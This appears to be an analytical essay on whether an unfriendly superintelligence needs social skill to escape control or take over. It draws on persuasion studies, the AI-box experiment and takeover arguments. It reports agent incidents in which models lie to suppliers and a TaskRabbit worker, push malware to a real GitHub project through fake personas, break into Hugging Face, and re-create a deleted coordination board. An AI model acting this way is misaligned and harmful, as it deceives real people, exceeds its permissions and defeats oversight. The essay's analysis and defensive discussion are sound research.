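Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to infer what others believe and want, and they often test it with stories like the one about Marta's letter. An experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a story in which a woman wrongly believes that an object is in a blue container. The models had to estimate how likely she was to look in each container. Some versions of the story included the object's true location. People who know the location can be misled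 into expecting her to know it too, a bias called the curse of knowledge.

GPT-5 gave the blue container a probability of about 100% in every version. GPT-4o-mini gave it only 12–35%, and seemed to be answering where the object could be instead of where she thought it was. GPT-4o gave it 43% when the prompt left out the true location and about 77% when the prompt included it, which is the opposite of the human bias.

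GPT-5's answer is correct, but a system that deals with people also has to predict their mistakes. For example, an owner who knows about a change of plan may assume that a supplier knows too (the curse of knowledge), and the program will serve him better if it expects this mistake.

Success on one kind of task does not guarantee success on others. *OmniToM* (2026) reports scores on seven theory-of-mind tasks. On one measure, GPT-5's scores ranged from 73 to 91, Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 79 to 96, and Mistral-Small 24B's from 44 to 86. The models' ranking also changed with the measure. GPT-5 beat Mistral-Large 123B on six of the seven tasks by one measure and lost to it on six by another.

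Researchers disagree about what such tests show. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) cites one study in which language models performed at the level of adult humans on tasks about what one person thinks another person thinks, and another in which models failed after trivial changes to the tasks. A model that has read thousands of stories in which an object is moved may recognize the pattern without keeping track of what each character believes. Understanding a story is also different from influencing people, so *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) examines whether models can plan actions that lead someone to hold a particular belief.

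None of these results isolates the effect of technical training on social ability. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o, and its developers trained it more heavily in step-by-step reasoning, but the two models differ in many other ways. Setting GPT-5 to reason for longer made no difference, because it was already nearly perfect at the lowest setting. A cleaner experiment would be to train a copy of a language model only on mathematics and code with automatic scoring, then test the original and the copy on the same stories. This would show whether technical training improves or weakens the model of people that the system had already learned from text. AlphaGo Zero is the nearest case of technical training without any text, and its games against itself could not have taught it that an opponent might be bored, proud or hungry.

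## How persuasive AI systems are, and how much persuasion a plan would take

A system that can work out where Marta thinks her letter is may still be unable to change her mind about anything. Researchers can only find out how persuasive a system is by testing it on people. Before they had systems worth testing, the best-known evidence came from a test without AI, which Bostrom cited in 2003.

### The AI-box experiment

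In 2002, Yudkowsky wanted to answer people who thought a dangerous AI would be harmless on a sealed computer with only a text link to its makers. He played the AI, and another person played a gatekeeper who alone could release it. The two talked in a private chat channel for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could decide beforehand never to give in, and would receive $10 in the first trial, or $20 in the second, for holding out. Yudkowsky could not offer real money, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release did not count.

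He reports in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that he won both trials. He then played three more with thousands of dollars at stake, winning the first and losing the other two.

Nobody has published transcripts of the AI-box experiments. In a mailing-list reply, *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002), Yudkowsky explained that people who read the transcript would say they wouldn't have been convinced. That may be true, but without transcripts nobody else can check why the gatekeepers gave in. The gatekeepers were also far from a random sample. The early ones favoured sealing an AI in a box and could not imagine being talked out of it, while the later ones seemed to Yudkowsky merely curious. Releasing an imaginary AI harms nobody, and in the early trials it cost the gatekeeper only a few dollars. Even if the five gatekeepers had been chosen at random, three wins would be compatible with a true success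 rate from about 15% to 95%. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

The persuader was also human. If the reports are accurate, an AI with only human powers of persuasion might sometimes get out of a box, but the trials provide no evidence about what a superhuman persuader could do.

### Tests against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people who persuade competitively or professionally. The study included four experiments with preregistered analysis plans and collected 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 paid online participants. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated the policy again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control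 group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved opinions by about 13 points relative to the control group, more than any group of human persuaders did.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
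| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They had chosen the policies themselves, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and were competing for a top prize of £1,000. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations.

Forty-three of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI, saw which of their own conversations had worked, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.20). The AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

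Slowing the AI down was much more effective. A debater typically took 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited it to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters (difference 0.0, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of people and AI systems, the number of claims closely predicted the size of the effect (R² = 0.89), and did so better than the number of accurate claims.

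The AI's advantage in persuasion therefore seems to come mostly from how much it can say. Stinson's paperclip machine outwits people by understanding their intentions, which is a different and more demanding ability.

Hackenburg and colleagues caution that experienced salespeople or negotiators might be more persuasive than the people in their study. All the persuaders were also strangers to their audience. A factory owner may well believe a foreman he has known for twenty years over a program that disagrees with him.

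### What makes a model persuasive

An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested which features make a system more persuasive by having 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Giving a model information about the person, such as their initial opinion and their reasons for it, added only 0.43 points to its effect. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence helped more, producing an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. But the claims also became less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to focus on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

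A model can therefore shift strangers' opinions on public policy without knowing much about them individually. It still relies on general knowledge from its training text about what people find relevant. A nine-minute chat about rail fares is also weak evidence of how well a model would negotiate with a particular supplier, where it helps to know specific facts, such as that he has a warehouse full of unsold wire.

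The experiments also bear on whether a system could teach itself to persuade, as a paperclip machine might by collecting records of successful negotiations. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations produced no significant gain. Using a second model to choose replies worked better. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how each reply would change a person's belief. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and the second model picked one. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, making it about as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o.

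So a system can become more persuasive through training, but this method took tens of thousands of conversations and a measurement of what each person thought afterwards. A system that had lost a dozen suppliers would have far less data.

### From opinions to costly actions

Persuading a supplier doesn't help an AI system unless the supplier then sends the wire. Several of the same researchers measured what people did as well as what they thought. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 UK adults and had AI models urge them to sign one of eight real petitions. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and submitted the form. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

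In the first experiment, the effects on opinions and on signatures were almost uncorrelated (0.05) across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. In the second, presenting information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition before, while most of the extra signatures came from people who already had, so the AI was largely getting sympathizers to do something they already approved of.

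The comparison with expert persuaders also included a test with real money. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more.

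These experiments asked people for little, such as a pound or an email address, and none asked anyone to risk a job, break a rule or commit a company's money. The AI's advantage might be larger or smaller for such decisions, and the petition results are a reason not to estimate it from changes in opinion.

The effects also fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

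Expanding a factory takes months. If the owner's enthusiasm faded as quickly as these participants' opinions did, a program that had won him over in one conversation would lose most of its influence before the new machines arrived. It would have to keep talking to him or give him another reason to stay, such as profit.

### Ability and willingness

The models in these experiments followed instructions to argue for ordinary causes. A model's skill at persuasion and its willingness to try can also vary independently.

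*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of whether AI models will try to persuade, regardless of whether they succeed. An attempt is any content that appears aimed at shaping someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions. One model is instructed to persuade, another plays a person who disagrees, and a third judges whether the persuader's latest message is an attempt. Because no human receives the messages, the test can include topics that would be unethical to try on people. Its 600 topics fall into six categories, ranging from harmless opinions to clearly harmful acts such as violence.

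The researchers, several of them at the safety research organisation FAR.AI, later tested newer models. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026), they report that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted persuasion on clearly harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro did so about 90% of the time at its low reasoning setting and about 25% at its high one. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so 35% of the time. However, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15–20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control over AI.

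These models have since been replaced, so the rates describe the start of 2026. But differences in ability can't explain such large gaps between them, because all were leading models of the same generation, and one changed its behaviour drastically with a single setting. Developers can evidently train a capable model to refuse, though some put more effort into it than others.

A system's refusal to persuade people on a user's behalf is weak evidence about what it would do for a goal of its own. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that their direct requests differ from threat models in which a system gradually and covertly builds a user's trust. A paperclip maximizer would try to persuade people, without being asked, whenever that increased the expected value of U. If refusing harmful requests kept its developers content, it would refuse them and pass the test. The test also does not cover AI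 agents carrying out tasks, at least one of which has tried to pressure a software maintainer.

### How much persuasion a plan needs

How much persuasion a plan needs depends on whose minds it has to change. A shift of a few points across a whole population can decide a close vote, because it doesn't matter which voters change their minds. The same average effect helps much less if the plan depends on one licensing official, because the system may be unable to persuade that particular person at all.

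A plan may also need only one person out of many, no matter which. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of persuading any given person, and that it approaches 200 people whose responses are independent. The chance that at least one agrees is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

A persuader who fails 99 times in 100 is therefore very likely to succeed in the end, provided that failure costs nothing. Now suppose instead that each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a 5% chance that the person raises the alarm, and a 94% chance of no result, and that the first alarm stops everything. Writing s for the chance of success, a for the chance of an alarm and n for the number of people, the chance of succeeding before an alarm is

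P = s/(s + a) × [1 − (1 − s − a)ⁿ]

With these numbers, P is about 17%. It is already 16% after the first 50 people, and the remaining 150 add less than one percentage point, because an alarm will probably have ended the campaign long before the list runs out.

For a long list, P depends almost entirely on the ratio of s to a. P would rise to about 29% if either the system became twice as persuasive or people became half as likely to raise the alarm. It would fall to 9% if people became twice as likely to raise the alarm. Whether people report odd requests can therefore matter as much as how well they resist them.

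The percentages are invented, and no experiment has measured either of them. The sum also omits several features of real situations:

- People's responses may not be independent. In the extreme case, an argument works on everyone or on no one. If there is a 1% chance that it works, approaching 200 people gives the same 1% chance as approaching one.
- An attempt with no result may still leave the person more receptive or more suspicious, and she may mention it to a colleague.
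- Somebody may ignore an alarm, or an alarm may come after the success and undo it.
- The person who agrees may lack the authority to do what the plan requires, or may think better of it the next morning. If two people have to agree independently, a chance of 1% each becomes one in ten thousand.
- A system could learn from its failures, so that s rises as it goes along.

This calculation applies to plans that people would object to if they understood what the system was after. It doesn't apply to most of the plan for a small paperclip company. A supplier who receives an order for wire, for example, has no reason to raise the alarm, because he wants to sell wire.

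### Whether more intelligence brings more influence

A superintelligence might have a much better chance than 1% with each person. In *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, the writer Richard Hanania doubts that extra intelligence would bring enough influence to take over the world, though he says his confidence is low. He thinks most problems are either so easy that more intelligence adds nothing or so hard that it barely helps. He suggests that no amount of intelligence would get Xi Jinping to resign, move to America and dream of playing for the Kansas City Chiefs.

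Hanania considers controlling a society a very hard problem. A program can master chess by playing against itself because its simulated games are real games of chess. But a simulated society may be nothing like the real one, and the machine could only test the simulation properly if it already had the control it sought. Societies also become complicated faster than they grow, because n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A party of three has 3 relationships to track, while a party of six has 15. Even if the machine took one opportunity at a time instead of following a master plan, each step would be harder than the last, and people would have time to adapt and build other AIs to oppose it. Hanania concludes that a paperclip maximizer would realize this and settle for making its company more efficient.

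That conclusion doesn't follow just because taking control would be difficult. Suppose the safe course yields a million paperclips, and an attempt to take control yields 10¹⁷ with probability p and otherwise none. If the machine values every paperclip equally, the attempt has the higher expected value whenever p is above 10⁻¹¹, or one in a hundred billion. Hanania's conclusion therefore holds only if the chance of success is practically zero, as in the football example, or if the machine has a better option, such as waiting until the odds improve.

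Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, objects that Bostrom treats great intelligence as virtual omnipotence, enough to outsmart eight billion people who do not want to be enslaved. He argues that greater speed only saves time, because a slower machine could do the same things if people were willing to wait. MIRI replies that saving time is the danger. A machine that thought a million times faster than a person could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour.

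An AI's speed is less of an advantage in persuasion, because the other person still thinks at human speed. However quickly the AI writes an email, a supplier needs a few minutes to read it and perhaps a week to discuss it with his partner. Speed still helps, though. In the experiments with debaters, the AI was 4.2 points more persuasive at full speed and length than when the researchers restricted it. A fast AI can also hold thousands of conversations at once.

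The measurements partly support Hanania. In the 2025 experiments, a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. At that rate, ten more points would take roughly two million times as much computing power. But scale is not the only way to improve, since two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points because their developer had trained them differently after the initial stage. AI systems also don't seem to be limited to human levels of persuasion. In the first two experiments against experts, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect above the AI average, though the AI exceeded the human range by only a few points on a 100-point scale.

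The forum post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that a small advantage in persuasion may be enough. Some people have taken control of whole countries with ordinary human influence, so an AI would not need superhuman influence. It could support many ambitious people at once, concentrate on those who made progress, and wait years for a crisis. The post grants that there is something like an efficient market for power, in which people notice new ways of gaining it and push back. It answers the objection that successful dictators were mostly lucky by arguing that someone who backs many candidates needs less luck with any one of them.

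This answer works only if one failure does not expose the other attempts. Thousands of would-be dictators have failed without exposing the few who succeeded, because they were not working together. An AI's candidates would all have the same backer, so if one talked, investigators could find the rest. The AI's chances would be near the 87% in the first calculation if each failure stayed separate, but near the 17% in the second if one failure exposed everything. Patience could make exposure more likely, since the AI would have to keep the secret for longer.

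One reader of the post asked what an AI would do with such influence if it still couldn't run a civilization without people. Another replied that it would convince everyone that AI was safe, speed up the building of robots, and take over once the robots could replace people's labour.

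## What AI agents have done when a task led through people

Since 2025, companies and testers have put AI agents in charge of shops and given them long technical tasks with internet access. Some of these agents had to deal with customers and employees. Others had tasks that required nobody's help, but one of them still lied to strangers. To compare the cases, it helps to ask what the task was, whether success depended on a person, what the agent did, and whether social skill decided the outcome.

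| Case | Task | People whose cooperation the task required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office shop, 2025 | Make a profit | Customers, people restocking the shop | Losses at first, few losing weeks later |
| High-street shop, 2026 | Make a profit | Customers, staff, contractors | Still losing money in September |
| Simulated vending machines, 2026 | Make the most money | None, since the suppliers and rivals were simulated | The winner broke the most agreements |
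| Government cyber test, July 2026 | Retrieve data from a test network | None by the intended route | A software maintainer refused the agent's request |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | A cybersecurity evaluation | None | The agents broke in |

### A shop in an office

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to its customers, who were Anthropic employees, through a workplace chat service. People from Andon Labs restocked the shop for an hourly fee.

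Claudius lost money. It was good at finding suppliers and refused orders for dangerous items, but customers talked it into handing out discount codes and giving away goods, including a tungsten cube. It lost the most by buying a lot of metal cubes and selling them below cost.

One employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when they were 99% of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced it would end the discounts, but was offering them again within days. If an item costs a shop $3 and sells for $4, a 25% discount removes the whole profit. With even a crude model of human behavior, Claudius could have predicted that customers would keep asking for discounts as long as asking worked.

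Other mistakes had little to do with social judgement. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

For the next phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs used newer models and gave the agent better tools, including a customer database and a display of what each item had cost. In December, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reported that weeks in which the shop lost money had largely disappeared. A second agent now acted as the shop's chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but the chief executive still approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and it tripled refunds. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have made money despite the chief executive.

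One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. An agent that must look up an item's cost before naming a price is harder to talk into a loss, even if it is no better at judging the customer. The shop therefore became more successful partly because this procedure reduced Claudius's need for social skill.

The procedure did not protect Claudius from customers who set out to fool it. One claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted on what to name the chief executive, then convinced Claudius that a staff member called Mihir had won the job. When another reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that customer as a guard for less than California's minimum wage. People had to step in each time. The shop did well until somebody tried to exploit it, much like the superhuman Go program that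 lost to opponents who searched for its weaknesses.

Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the model to be helpful, which led it to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, the agent had trouble because training on human approval had taught it to please people, rather than because it lacked practice with them. That training prepared it poorly for refusing discounts.

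### A shop with employees

A year later, in a larger experiment, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district for $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders wanted to learn what an AI manager could and could not handle, rather than make a profit.

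Luna, which ran on a Claude model, had to deal with far more people than Claudius did. It advertised for staff, interviewed applicants and hired two. It found painters through a review site, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), it also forgot to schedule anyone for the opening weekend, but persuaded one of its new employees to come in at the last minute. The founders had to help with the lease and sometimes with permits.

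Luna, an AI agent, hired two people without telling them up front that an AI would be their only boss. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes an interview in which an applicant remarked that Luna's camera was off, and Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. An applicant who learned only after taking the job that their boss was an AI might well have felt deceived, so the omission was a social mistake even if nobody resigned over it.

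The shop had lost about $13,000 by the time of that report, and Luna calculated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even. Rent alone is about $250 a day. Luna had also ordered too many kinds of scented candle. In September, t3n's *KI-Agentin als Chefin* (2026) reported that the shop was still losing money but that its staff were content.

Luna kept its employees' goodwill and still missed its goal, which is the opposite of what one would expect if poor social skill were the main obstacle. But some of that goodwill may be due to Andon Labs, which is the legal employer, guarantees the staff's pay and arranges what they are owed if Luna cancels a shift. A bad decision by Luna therefore hurts them much less than the same decision by an ordinary boss would. The experiment doesn't show whether people would stay with an AI manager that had no company behind it.

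### Rivals and suppliers in a simulation

Andon Labs also tests agents in a simulated vending business, where a year passes quickly and no real money is at stake. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which an agent manages stock and prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to exploit it. The score is an average over five runs.

Social weaknesses seem to cost agents money here too. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports results of over $7,000 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which started with $500, compared with a human baseline of $63,000. It attributes the gap to lapses in negotiating, checking suppliers and keeping to a strategy. This explanation is a summary's interpretation and doesn't show how much each weakness cost.

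In a competitive version in July 2026, three newer models ran rival vending machines on the same simulated street and could email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that it broke 11 agreements, far more than its rivals, and lied to suppliers.

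Opus 5, the winner, used very different methods from Claudius, which had given goods away to anyone who asked nicely. Both agents came from the same company and had much the same goal, but Opus 5 was competing with other programs, while Claudius was serving colleagues of the people who had built it.

The final balances don't establish Retail Systems' claim that Opus 5 won only by lying and breaking deals, because the model, which broke 11 agreements, may also have chosen better stock. To measure how much the lies earned, researchers would have to run the same model with a rule against lying. Real suppliers also talk to one another and may stop dealing with a customer who cheats them, so a strategy that made money over a simulated year may fail outside the simulation.

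### A technical task that turned to people

An agent with a purely technical task may also turn to people when it gets stuck. An early case appears in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. The Alignment Research Center, a safety research group, tested whether the model could get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. GPT-4 asked a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said it had a vision impairment, and the worker then helped.

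The lie worked, but GPT-4 had a lot of help from a human tester. The tester had steered it towards hiring someone on the site, and operated the site for it because it could not browse the web. The request was also small, and the person who received it did small tasks for strangers as a job.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity test in which nobody steered the agents towards people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says each agent had to find a protected piece of data, called the flag, in a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse because it wanted to measure everything the models could do.

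In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 failed to reach the flag by permitted means, then submitted a change containing malicious code to a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A volunteer maintainer had to approve the change before it could take effect. The agent researched the maintainers, wrote to them under invented names, and used a second false identity to vouch for its code.

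A computer science student, Sinan Can Demir, noticed the malicious code and posted a warning. According to NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, a Reuters report, the agent used two accounts to tell him he was mistaken and explain why in detail. Demir thought the agent was human and briefly wondered whether he was accusing somebody unfairly. He then checked the code with Anthropic's own Claude chatbot, which confirmed his suspicions, and stood by his warning. The maintainer rejected the change.

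The agent clearly had some social skill. It passed for two people, gave plausible technical arguments and made someone who was right doubt himself. In *Incident Report*, Willison (2026) quotes reasoning from AISI's technical paper in which the agent plans to make the second account's support look independent. That plan requires a model of how readers judge a dispute, which the agent could have learned from the many online arguments in its training text.

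The agent was much less successful at getting the maintainer's trust. Both identities were new, and the run lasted about a day and a half, which is very little time to become a trusted contributor. The episode also resembles the calculation in which a persuasion campaign ends at the first alarm. Demir raised the alarm, and the agent failed to argue him out of it. AISI adds that in several cases only human vigilance prevented success, and by a narrow margin.

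Persuading the maintainer would almost certainly not have produced the flag anyway. The agent had assumed that the test network used software from this project, but the project had nothing to do with the test, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). The agent had to get past a person only because it had chosen the wrong route, and better social skill would only have taken it further along that route.

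The set-up had encouraged Claude Mythos 5 to look for other ways to complete the task. Constantin (2026) explains in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that an error in the instructions prohibited the intended solution, which made the task very hard or impossible within the rules. But AISI found similar behaviour in some runs where the instructions were correct.

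### Whether the agent knew that people were real

In August, AISI could not say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. AISI and Anthropic investigated this separately and published their results in October. Both used replays, in which researchers restart a model many times from a point in the record of its work and let it continue.

Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one such point, compared with 0–13% for three other models (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). All four models faced the same situation, so the situation alone does not explain the attack.

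Infobae reports that a warning that real people could be harmed, which Anthropic added to the model's notes before the attack began, reduced the 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and inserting explicit evidence that the developers were real raised this to 5%. Anthropic calls the effect momentum, because the model seemed to conclude from its own progress notes that its approach had already been approved.

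AISI's results look worse. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), AISI repeatedly edited a summary of the agent's work to say that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, but the attack rate did not fall. The summary described what the model had done so far, so these replays may be more like Anthropic's later ones, in which the model had already committed itself. The wording of the warnings may also have mattered.

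When researchers asked Mythos 5 whether going ahead would be harmful, it often agreed that it would, and then went ahead. At other times it reasoned that the maintainers were part of the simulation, while describing other users in the same conversation as real. AISI calls this motivated reasoning. The model sometimes mistook real people for simulated ones but never wrongly argued that simulated people were real.

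These results bear on Stinson's objection that a machine able to manipulate people would understand what they want and so would not follow its orders in destructive ways. Mythos 5 could state that an action would harm a person and still take it. The example is small in scale, and a model's answer to a question may not reflect what drives its actions, but it is some evidence that training can produce a system that knows people's interests without acting on that knowledge.

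An agent that really believed the maintainers were simulated would have used the same social skills on them, just as a human would in the thought experiment about bribing an unconscious simulation of a Go player. The agent's belief about the maintainer made no difference to him.

Mythos 5 has attacked software projects without permission, and according to Kumari, AISI noted that other models also did so in simulated tests.

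### A break-in with hardly any people in it

Two weeks before the AISI incident, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They too had a cybersecurity task, but they made progress by exploiting software flaws and relying on one another.

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* gives OpenAI's account of how the agents worked together. Over several weeks, they used one of the company's internal systems as a message board to share findings and assign one another tasks. OpenAI rebuilt the system and deleted the board, but the agents re-created it by another method and resumed collaborating.

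In OpenAI's account, as the magazine reports it, no agent tries to persuade an employee of either company. The agents could restore their message board by technical means, so they didn't need anyone's permission. People mattered to them mainly as defenders who closed off routes, and the agents only had to find another route to get past them.

Coordinating with other agents is a social ability, since it requires dividing up work and relying on what others report, but it is not a human-facing one. Like the copies of DORA in Diplomacy, the Hugging Face agents had partners that had learned the same habits, so their success is little evidence of how they would have managed with human colleagues. One of AISI's agents also left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

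### How far the cases can be generalised

Critics disagree about how much the incidents reveal about the agents. In Scientific American, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that testers built agents to find weaknesses in software, put them in flawed or permissive environments, and got the behavior they had asked for. She thinks calling this "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind it. Willison is likewise unsurprised that agents with open internet access and no cyber filters attacked real targets.

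Schneier, in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, read the exact instructions that AISI published and concluded that the models, like a genie, had found loopholes in the rules without breaking them. AISI had not told the agents to leave strangers alone, because it had not thought this necessary for models trained to behave well. A human contractor with the same instructions would probably have understood that lying to a student was not part of the job. Most of the models in the replays seem, from their behaviour, to have understood this too.

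Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, is more worried. Similar behaviour has appeared at several developers despite their large financial incentives to prevent it, which he takes as a sign that it is hard to remove. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* accepts part of each explanation, citing a failure of operational security as well as the model's motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions.

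Under either explanation, a technical objective led an agent to deceive people when it had nearly run out of other ideas. It is less clear how often that would happen elsewhere. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about a fifth of its runs, but some of those runs had faulty instructions, and the runs were not independent because agents reused what earlier ones had left behind. A single line of activity by one agent accounts for most of the 19 actions.

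Such incidents also seem to be rare across tests. Anthropic searched its records after four earlier cases in which its models had reached the real internet from what they had been told was an offline simulation. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts flagged by an automated scan and found no other case as serious. The search did not cover AISI's tests, and a reviewer built on the same family of models as the agents might miss some of the things they missed.

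The agents in all these cases were pursuing tasks that people had given them. Anthropic says Mythos 5 stayed on its assigned task throughout and had no aims of its own, so the incident shows how an agent may treat people as a means to someone else's goal. A paperclip machine would have a goal its makers did not intend, and might have years instead of days to pursue it.

All of these agents had also learned from human text before being given a task. Mythos 5 could invent a German engineer called Lena Brandt because it had read a lot of writing by real engineers. No one has yet run the experiment with an agent trained without such text. It might keep trying the network until its time runs out, or find a technical route that the others missed.

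## How the answer changes models of unfriendly superintelligence

An agent that had never learned about people might reach its goal by technical means, or it might get stuck at the first step that required human help. Anyone who models an unfriendly superintelligence has to assume one or the other, and that assumption determines where defenders look for threats.

A system needs social skill only if it can't reach its goal without it. A system that doesn't need social skill may still use it, so there are three threat models to compare: the system needs social skill, it neither needs it nor has it, or it doesn't need it but has it and uses it.

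### Three threat models

If the machine needs social skill, the harm starts when someone agrees to a request, such as leaving the paperclip machine running over a holiday or connecting it to a network. Each request looks reasonable to the person who receives it, so the plan can go unnoticed until quite late. The earliest warning signs would be in how the machine deals with people. It might give two colleagues different accounts of the same job, ask one of them to keep something quiet, or take its requests to whoever refuses least often. Organisations already have defences against employees who behave like this. They can require approval from a second person who has not talked to the machine, check its claims against records it can't edit, and make it easy for staff to report an odd request. Keeping the machine ignorant of people, as the STEM AI proposal would, gives the most protection in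 this case because every route to harm requires knowledge of people.

If the machine neither has nor needs social skill, people may learn of its plan only from the effects. It might copy itself to rented servers or break into a power company's control system without having to persuade anyone. The early signs would be technical, such as unexplained network traffic, computing bills too high for the assigned work, or attempts to switch off logging. Training staff to resist manipulation would do little good. Defenders would have to isolate the machine's network, restrict its accounts, keep control of the factories and laboratories that could build what it designs, and monitor its actions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Leaving information about people out of the training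 data would offer little protection, since a system trained only on science and engineering could be very good at the skills these routes require. It might depend on human labour for a while, but it could buy much of that through a market without understanding the workers.

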